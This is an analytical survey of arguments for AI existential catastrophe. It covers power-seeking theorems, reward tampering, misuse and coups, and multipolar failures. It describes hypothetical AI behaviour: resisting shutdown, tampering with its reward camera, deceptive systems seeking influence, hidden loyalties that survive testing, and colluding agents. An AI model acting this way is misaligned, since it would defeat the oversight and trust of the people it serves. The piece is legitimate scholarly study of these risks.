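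Optimal agents do not necessarily seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one path keeps three final states within reach and another leads to only two of them. The first path has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal with probability 2/3, so for most goals the optimal agent takes the path with less power.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorems assume that the agent has found the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues point out that this can be odd, because some sequence of choices would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Trained systems rarely act optimally, and in most real tasks they can't see the whole state of the world. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold anyway, but they haven't proved it.

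The theorems also count every reshuffled goal equally, but developers don't pick goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. The system may also learn a goal that differs from the reward function its developers chose. If a system trained to open boxes has come to value keys, we can't predict what it will do from a theorem about policies that are optimal for opening boxes.

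*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing power-seeking as "proven or measured" in the settings where proof or measurement is currently possible. It cites the results on optimal policies, measurements in small simulated grid worlds, and results on learned goals, which need assumptions about how those goals fit the training. This is a fair description of those settings, but none of the theorems covers how much they have in common with a large trained model.

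The results also depend on the shape of the environment. The most widely applicable ones are for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, and they work best for irreversible choices. Such an agent tends not to *stay* in any one particular state, but it may well pass through it, as a robot might cross the centre of a room many times without staying there forever. The agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it tends to avoid entering at all.

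Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. The step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense is their conjecture, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking policies disempower others.

### Does the count predict anything?

Thorstad disputes how people use the theorems, both in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and in his 2026 paper. One of his objections is that people use them at the wrong step of the argument. A theorem about shutdown would help explain why we couldn't just turn off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying to do so. In the theorems, power means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales would want it.

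Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to manipulate. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. In the example of the fork, ten harmless final states on the left would make going left optimal with probability 10/13. Either adding enough of these states would make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that they are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it replaces the count of states with an assumption about what agents care about.

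Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the share of reshuffled values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. Similarly, an AI with decent training and some ability to learn morality might reliably prefer shutdown to harming people, however many harmful options it has.

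A defender can reply that the theorems show how much training has to accomplish. If few goals are compatible with accepting shutdown, developers need a reliable way to find one of them. This seems right, but the two sides still disagree about whether training will give AI systems lasting scruples, and the theorems don't address that.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in arguments for catastrophic resistance to shutdown. These arguments have to cover agents with several goals, in situations where their actions would lead to existential catastrophe, so they also need a further assumption about how little weight the agents give to human welfare.

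### Random desires without the reinforcement learning

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask a similar question. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks which acts would probably be rational for her. He assumes for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that random choice is a reasonable way to model them.

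Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk. Some people reply that the costs of acquiring resources would be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something you don't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires, which we were supposed to know nothing about.

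He finds that Sia would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

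The bias towards having more choices is the one closest to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, but it isn't obviously a bias towards taking over the world. As Thorstad reports, Gallow suggests that disempowering humans might reduce Sia's options, since Sia would have fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that the biases only weakly support the expectation of catastrophe.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow and Thorstad with a partial defence. He drops the assumption that goals are sums of rewards over time and considers agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Tarsney assumes that we have no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome over another, that we can't rule out any goal in advance, and that the agent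 cares about something.

Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another offers and something extra, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the first position extends the second in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and would even take some risk to reach it. Having more money might be an example, if it improved the odds of achieving any goal at all. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely meet these conditions, because most involve giving something up.

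He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what such agents would choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that would be satisfied with any outcome but one prefers A, which guarantees success, to B, which gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers B, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. We therefore can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals, such as how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

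The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the goal, no position is better, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney's result is therefore most informative about an AI with a real chance of dominating the world. It is much less informative about one AI among many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives.

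Even absolute power needn't come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings the others suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer. That is presumably the situation between humans and a misaligned AI, but Tarsney leaves the formal analysis to future work. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

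### An agent that seizes control of its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more specific argument that ends in catastrophe and doesn't assume random goals. Ngo and colleagues had suggested that a system might fixate on its feedback mechanism, and this paper gives a reason to expect it.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines the reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward then matches the paper. From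 then on, the agent tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy can always further reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans will interfere, so the agent eventually leaves no energy for us.

The argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
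2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the physical signal.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If it has a rich enough set of actions, it can probably achieve anything that we can't rule out on theoretical grounds.
6. It would probably beat a weaker agent, such as humanity, in any contest it is possible to win.

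Each of these assumptions can be challenged separately. An agent that had seen only chessboards might strongly favor the idea that reward comes from winning at chess. An agent that plans only a few minutes ahead might not expect enough benefit from the experiment to run it. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sighted agents, and agents that imitate people, as possible solutions, but have concerns about both.

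A deeper objection is that training a system with reward doesn't have to make reward the system's goal. A chess program could earn reward just by trying to win. A defender can reply that an agent facing an unfamiliar video game has to watch its score to work out what counts as success, and so has to reason about where reward comes from. That is true, but the agent could understand where reward comes from without caring about reward above everything else, and the argument works only if it cares that much.

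### Comparing a new theorem with these

Suppose someone proves that most reward functions make it optimal for an AI to copy itself onto other computers. Whether this adds anything depends on the proof's assumptions. If the proof reshuffles rewards and treats copying as a way to keep more states within reach, it applies the theorem of Turner and colleagues to a new action. It would be a real advance if the proof derived the AI's goals from a model of how training works, or if the result held for agents that are competent but not optimal.

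A proof that copying increases power wouldn't show that agents would do it, because gaining power can slow an agent's progress toward its goal. Results also differ in what they mean by "likely." Turner and colleagues compare how many reshuffled goals favor each option, while Gallow counts an act as convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than it would be by picking at random. With ten acts available, a probability of 11 percent would be enough.

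The last thing to check is how a paper gets from its theorem to catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues rely on competition for energy, and Turner and colleagues on a conjecture about resources. An AI that copies itself widely may be hard to shut down, but that alone doesn't mean humanity has lost control of its future. A theorem about when one agent's gain in power must permanently reduce everyone else's would add more to the baseline than another proof that having options is useful.

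## Misuse and the seizure of power by people

The arguments so far concern AI systems that pursue a goal nobody intended. AI could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what someone asked, and this danger would remain even if engineers solved misalignment completely. For example, a terrorist might get expert help with a weapon, or a president might command an army of machines that never disobey.

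### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers often divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. Misalignment is a kind of accident in this scheme. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk, in which technology changes people's circumstances in ways that push even careful, well-meaning people toward dangerous choices.

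They separate the categories by asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made much difference. A more cautious engineer might prevent an accident, and a criminal without access to a system can't misuse it. When the risk is structural, changing any one agent's behaviour barely affects it. On one interpretation of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

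Many real cases involve more than one category. The Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Better engineering or less pressure on the engineers might have helped.

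### What alignment leaves unsolved

In the narrow technical sense, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an aligned system far better than humans at all intellectual work would still be very dangerous. If a misaligned system of this kind could overpower humanity for its own purposes, an obedient one could do so for its owner. Alignment makes this kind of misuse easier, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions.

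This doesn't follow from the definition of alignment alone, because it depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system that serves only one company could harm everyone else, but a system could instead be aligned with the interests of every being that matters morally. In principle, then, researchers could reduce the risk from misalignment without helping tyrants.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that current techniques work this way. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to people with bad aims. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around this training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a language model provides the feedback for training, acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

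This is decent evidence that refusals are fragile, but weaker evidence that alignment research makes a catastrophe more likely overall, since the same research may prevent other catastrophes. The arguments below don't depend on that stronger claim, only on aligned AI remaining available to people who would misuse it.

### Weapons within reach of many people

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the most general argument about weapons. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because the material for a bomb is very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb from everyday materials, Bostrom argues, a ban on physics research would not have kept the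 method secret for long, and eventually enough people would have used such bombs to destroy many cities.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless we leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

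Bostrom calls these destructive few the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million belongs to it, a world of eight billion has about 8,000 such people. Halving their number would help surprisingly little, because it would save us only if the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation lies between 4,000 and 8,000. We don't know that number. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each power of ten equally likely. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving the residual would avert disaster in about 7.5 percent of cases (0.3 divided by 4). Bostrom's rough figure is 5 or 10 percent.

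Easily made weapons are only one way for the world to be vulnerable. A technology might instead reward whichever state attacks first, or lead millions of people to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. An experiment that everyone believed safe might also destroy the planet. Some of these dangers are structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest, for example, that AI could help a state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, which would pressure both sides to strike early in a crisis. Even the danger from easily made weapons is partly structural, because stopping one person changes little when thousands could attack.

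AI matters here mainly as a source of expertise. Groups of very capable people can already build biological weapons, so an AI that surpassed them at all intellectual work could supply that knowledge to anyone who got past its safeguards. The early evidence was mixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which access to a language model made no significant difference to how viable people's attack plans were, compared with the internet alone, but they also cite 2025 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that newer models do help.

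Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments have relied too much on the usual objection, that biological weapons require laboratory skills people can't learn from text. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. His success doesn't show how hard it would be to build a biological weapon, but it is a reason not to count on a lack of laboratory skills as a safeguard.

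### Why mass death may not be enough

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis could be true without an existential catastrophe. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or as global GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15 percent is 1.2 billion deaths, which would leave 6.8 billion survivors. He mentions a separate, existential version of the hypothesis but mostly sets it aside.

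Extinction is much harder to bring about. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the American research organisation RAND describes his team's search for ways AI could kill everyone. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched every nuclear warhead. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team still judged extinction possible and considered engineered pandemics a plausible route. The AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, have enough human help and secrecy, and keep operating after society collapsed.

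A human attacker could supply the aim, but the ability to keep going is harder to explain in a misuse scenario, because someone or something has to pursue the last survivors after the attacker's supplies and helpers are gone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that extinction needn't happen all at once, since an AI that had taken control could carry out its plan over billions of years. This is a good defense of the misalignment argument, but it doesn't apply to a terrorist who makes one attack and controls nothing afterwards.

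This argument seems more promising if its endpoint is irreversible collapse. RAND researchers warned in November 2025 that a biological disaster could lead to cascading failures if it disabled the workers who keep hospitals, transport, water and energy running. But people might still rebuild, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports an earlier argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

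Bostrom's story suggests why recovery might fail. Survivors would remember or rediscover the easy weapon, and somebody could use it again as soon as they had rebuilt enough industry. If no defence were ever possible, civilisation might never get past that point. A proposer who argues that weapons could lead to existential catastrophe needs a reason like this for why recovery would fail, and this one depends heavily on the claim that no defence would ever arrive.

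Bostrom argues that protecting against the whole range of easily made weapons, including ones nobody has thought of yet, would require mass surveillance good enough to catch people while they are still preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. One objection in the forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also work against a biological threat. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, since he describes targeted measures, such as closer control of DNA synthesis, as partial protection. He leaves open whether mass surveillance would be desirable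 overall. A government with that much surveillance could also stop every rebellion before it began.

### Totalitarian control that never ends

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that world government, which some people favor as a protection against global catastrophes, could be worse than the catastrophes because it could lead to totalitarianism. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he estimated a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

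Totalitarian states have so far tended not to last. In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan attributes this partly to succession. A regime survives only if its next leaders remain committed to it. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their commitment. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that helps solve the succession problem, and about a world government with no rivals.

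AI could help with both problems. If AI systems did the research, a closed country might keep up with its rivals without exposing its elite to foreign ideas. A ruler might also hand power to an AI instead of a human heir. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system that follows its owner's goals as they change from one that permanently keeps the goals its owner has now. A living ruler would want the first kind, but one who hoped to impose his ideology on later centuries might choose the second.

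Still, a terrible regime is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. To become one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, it would have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Even the thousand years in Caplan's estimate would not be permanent. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists this among the weakest parts of his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

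The main objection is that the path involves several unlikely steps, which *Stable totalitarianism* gives as a reason to treat the problem as a lower priority. To use invented figures, if gaining dominance, crushing resistance and preventing all later change each had a 10 percent chance, and the steps were independent, the probability of completing all three would be 0.1 percent. A defender can reply that the steps aren't independent, since the AI that won a regime its dominance could also police the population and enforce the founder's rules. If winning dominance raised the chance of each later step to 50 percent, the total would be 2.5 percent, or 25 times as high. So the disagreement is largely about whether one advantage in AI would be enough for a regime to complete every step, or whether rivals would catch up first.

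### Coups that need few accomplices

A regime of this kind has to gain power first. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group might do it.

Someone who seizes power has always needed many other people, including soldiers willing to fire on crowds and officials willing to carry out illegal orders. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI could remove this protection without anyone planning it. Governments may automate their armies and offices because machines are cheaper or faster, or because a rival is automating. If these systems obey whoever is at the top, the leader can use them to carry out orders that human soldiers and officials would have refused.

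Someone without high office might seize power through *secret loyalties*. The people who train an AI system could make it serve them while it appears to serve everyone. It would pass its tests and spread through the army and the government, installed by buyers who thought it was neutral, and it would act on its loyalty only when the conspirators wanted it to. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

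A small group might also have sole access to the strongest systems, perhaps as executives of the leading company or officials in charge of a government project. They could then have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and propagandists, while their opponents had nothing comparable to help them detect or resist a plot. The three routes can reinforce one another, but a coup needn't use all of them, since a president with a loyal automated army, for example, may not need secrecy.

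One safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. This may stop ordinary users, but the plotters in these scenarios often control the training. They can leave the refusals out or remove them later, and outside inspectors might miss a secret loyalty. A ban on helping with coups therefore works only if someone other than the potential plotters can check and enforce it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise consider good governance especially important against catastrophic misuse of aligned AI.

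A commenter on Davidson's online post about the report argues that an attempted coup could make an AI takeover much easier. Plotters have to trust their AI with enormous power just when they can't easily use humans to control it, and a misaligned AI may keep that power. This is a good reason not to treat the two risks as alternatives. But even if alignment has succeeded, everyone else loses power, because the AI hands it back to the plotters.

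There is less evidence for this threat model than there is about weapons. Developers can already change a model's behaviour through further training, and their safeguards against misuse still fail. But an army that could fight and govern without human cooperation and a loyalty that stays hidden through years of use are both still forecasts.

A successful coup in one country would also fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The plotters would still have to extend their control to the rest of the world and make it permanent, so the argument about coups leads to existential catastrophe only when combined with the one about totalitarianism. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Whoever seized control of that economy could have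 power far beyond one country's borders. Citizens might also lose their influence without anybody seizing power, but that is a separate threat model.

### Finding the person behind the harm

We can tell misuse from misalignment in a new proposal by asking whether the disaster would still happen if the AI obeyed its operators perfectly. Perfect obedience would prevent the "infrastructure capture" disaster, in which AI systems with the wrong goal lock human crews out of the water supply. But if a general ordered the lockout to force a government to surrender, that would be misuse, and perfect obedience would make his plan more likely to work.

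Category names are less reliable. Grey and Segerie list biological weapons under misuse but put power concentration under "systemic" risks, which arise as AI becomes part of society. Someone who looked for AI-assisted dictatorship only in their misuse chapter might wrongly conclude that nobody had described it.

A misuse proposal can be matched to earlier work by asking what AI allows the people in it to do. If AI gives many individuals the ability to kill millions, the proposal belongs with the vulnerable-world argument. If it lets a few people rule without everyone else's cooperation, the closest predecessor is the coup argument. In an invented proposal called "judicial autopilot", a justice minister replaces judges with AI systems that secretly favour her party, then uses their rulings to cancel elections. The courtroom setting is new, but the coup argument already includes secret loyalties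 and the loss of people who could refuse to cooperate. The proposal would add more if it explained why no later generation could replace the AI judges, because the existing arguments are weakest on permanence.

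## Catastrophe through many systems and accumulated harm

In some arguments, many AI systems, companies and governments each contribute a little to a catastrophe, and removing any one of them would barely change the result. These arguments extend structural risk to existential catastrophe. They differ over whether the AI systems have to be misaligned. An argument that requires misalignment may be the power-seeking argument with more systems.

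### Competition that removes what we value

Bostrom gave an early version in 2002, in a class of existential risks he calls "whimpers". In these, a civilisation much more advanced than ours arises, then changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value are gone or almost gone.

The mechanism is evolution. Humans evolve slowly because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Machine intelligences, and human minds copied into computers, could reproduce almost instantly and redesign themselves, so competition among them would work much faster. Some, whom Bostrom calls "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on things that don't help them compete, perhaps music or friendship. Others would spend everything on growth and gradually outcompete the hobbyists.

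"Outcompete" can mean that the hobbyists' share of wealth shrinks or that they die out. To use invented figures, suppose that both groups start with equal wealth, and that the hobbyists' wealth grows by 2 percent a year while the others' grows by 3 percent. After 500 years the hobbyists are about 20,000 times richer than when they started, but they own less than 1 percent of the total. If the law protects their property almost perfectly, they suffer only this relative decline, which Bostrom says may or may not be bad enough to count as a whimper. If the law doesn't protect them that well, more efficient rivals may take what they have, and the hobbyists die out.

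A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that didn't. Bostrom therefore thinks the only safeguard may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But a world government without rivals is Caplan's greatest fear.

This argument does not require misaligned AI. The winners could be copies of ambitious people, or AI systems that faithfully increase their owners' wealth. The endpoint is a future with little or nothing that we would value, and it might involve extinction or only a permanent loss of influence. It might take a very long time, but Bostrom warns that much earlier choices could make it unavoidable, for instance by starting an unstoppable race to colonise space.

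Bostrom offers the argument as a "suggestive narrative", not a proof. Its weakest step is the assumption that competition will reward things we don't value. Play evolved in humans, presumably because it was useful, and other things we value might be useful in the future too. He replies that nothing guarantees this.

### Slow loss and sudden loss in the same forecast

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways of losing control. He assumes in both that researchers have failed to solve alignment.

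The first, which he calls "going out with a whimper", begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented. Machine learning works by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping those that score well, so it will help much more with the first kind of goal than with the second. The steps are as follows:

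1. Companies, police forces and legislatures use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profit or a reported sense of security.
2. The stand-ins come apart from the real goals. For example, police keep complaints down by hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain.
3. For a while, people notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, so they hand this job to AI as well, which also pursues something measurable.
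4. Attempts at reform run into the combined resistance of millions of systems pursuing simple goals. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.
5. Humans lose any real ability to influence where society is going.

There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really will get richer for a while, and the early stages will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

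The second way of losing control is "going out with a bang". If developers search through enough capable AI systems, some of those systems may seek influence for themselves and, like deceptively aligned systems, behave well to gain it. People can screen out these systems only while they understand more than the systems do. If they automate the screening, the automated inspectors may seek influence too.

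Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few of them misbehave. Their failures create conditions that other systems weren't trained for, and those systems fail too. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano thinks the damage might look like an ordinary breakdown of complicated machinery, except that afterwards humans would share the world with powerful systems they couldn't get rid of. Humans could also lose control without bloodshed. Military leaders might give an order, find that nothing happens, and discover that their emergency response depends on the same machines.

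Christiano accepts in the post that humanity could lose control suddenly after powerful AI has become common and familiar. Readers sometimes cite the post as an argument that control would be lost only gradually. This misreading is understandable, because he begins by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, and he doubts that one system will suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world.

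Both versions end in permanent disempowerment. Christiano remarks that none of the concerns in the post are novel, and the "bang" is indeed the power-seeking argument spread across many systems, with a chain of failures instead of a plan. The "whimper" is harder to classify. It also looks like a kind of power-seeking if AI systems fight reform because it would lower their scores. If people instead fail to notice the problem or agree on a solution, the mechanism is different, but it is then less clear why they could never recover.

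### Companies that no longer need people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had argued for more research on groups of AI systems but had not described how such groups might cause extinction. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives several stories of how this might happen, the best known of which is the "production web".

The scenario starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon proves able to do nearly all of the managers' work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can agree deals much faster than people can. Within a few years they have replaced almost all their human workers, who receive generous payoffs, and they no longer need anything from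 companies outside the group.

Consumers have little to complain about at first, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. This also makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

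Critch retells the story in several versions, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed by companies. In the fastest, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company within five months and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave it.

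In the production web, competition sustains the process by rewarding whoever produces faster. This suggests reducing the competitive pressure and giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing humans aside. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

His "flash war" stories apply the idea to weapons. Two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, setting off a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. The AI is faulty, not misaligned, and the policy of answering threats with threats turns its error into a war. Critch doesn't explain how the war would kill everyone, and the RAND team doubted that nuclear weapons could.

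Critch acknowledges that the blogger Scott Alexander had already described an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans and come to disregard human values, and that Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" has a similar plot. He mainly adds the claim that the result doesn't depend on who does what. So moving the production web to a new industry, or changing the order in which jobs disappear, would not produce a new threat model.

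### Many smaller harms and a trigger

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that most writers have imagined existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Ord, for example, explicitly excludes a combination of events that is merely bad in total. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is a huge, abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

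A simplified electrical grid shows how a small trigger can have a large effect. Suppose five power lines share a load of 100 units, so each carries 20, and each can carry up to 26. If one line fails, the other four carry 25 each and the grid keeps working. If a second line fails, the remaining three would have to carry about 33 each, so they fail too. The second failure was no bigger than the first, but the first had used up most of the spare capacity. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that AI could use up society's spare capacity in many areas at once.

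Her illustration, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the scenario, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and household devices give criminals a way into critical infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust one another or their governments enough to cooperate on repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

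This kind of catastrophe does not require misaligned AI. Criminals and governments cause much of the harm by misusing systems that work as intended, and employers add to it by automating jobs. The accumulated harm ends in irreversible collapse. Bales's threat model of interacting AI harms is of the same type.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread worldwide, but a much weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since the world recovered from the disruption she describes. Her scenario also doesn't explain what would stop survivors from restoring the power supply over the following decades or centuries.

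She also answers the complaint that the hypothesis is too complicated to be useful. She thinks the complexity is realistic and helps regulators decide what to monitor. They could share data across sectors, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI. However, she does not explain how to determine the critical thresholds. Without them, it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that merely has many problems.

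### How AI agents fail together

The accumulative hypothesis is about harm to society as a whole. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, look more closely at what happens between the AI systems. Earlier surveys mostly considered one AI system at a time, or considered competition between the companies and countries that build them. Hammond and colleagues classify the failures that arise when advanced AI agents interact:

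- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents want compatible things but fail to act together. Two self-driving cars that meet on a narrow road might both swerve to the same side.
- *Conflict* occurs when agents want different things and harm each other or waste resources in the struggle.
- *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate at someone else's expense.

They add seven factors that can contribute to these failures, including selection pressures, network effects and a lack of trust. One of their cases is collusion between pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. This could happen without anyone planning it. If two stations across the road from each other match every price cut within minutes, each station's software learns that cutting prices gains nothing, and drivers pay more at both.

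All three failures can occur even if every agent does what its owner wants, as the petrol station's software does. When people hand decisions to many agents, the agents can interact in ways that nobody tested, and the harm depends on what they control. Collusion over petrol costs drivers money, while miscoordination between systems that control nuclear weapons could start Critch's flash war. The three categories describe how groups of agents fail, so anyone who proposes a threat model based on them still has to specify the final outcome and explain why the damage would be permanent.

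| Argument | Cause | Speed | Endpoint | Needs misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary whimper | Competition rewards agents that spend nothing on what we value | Possibly very slow | Loss of nearly everything we value | No |
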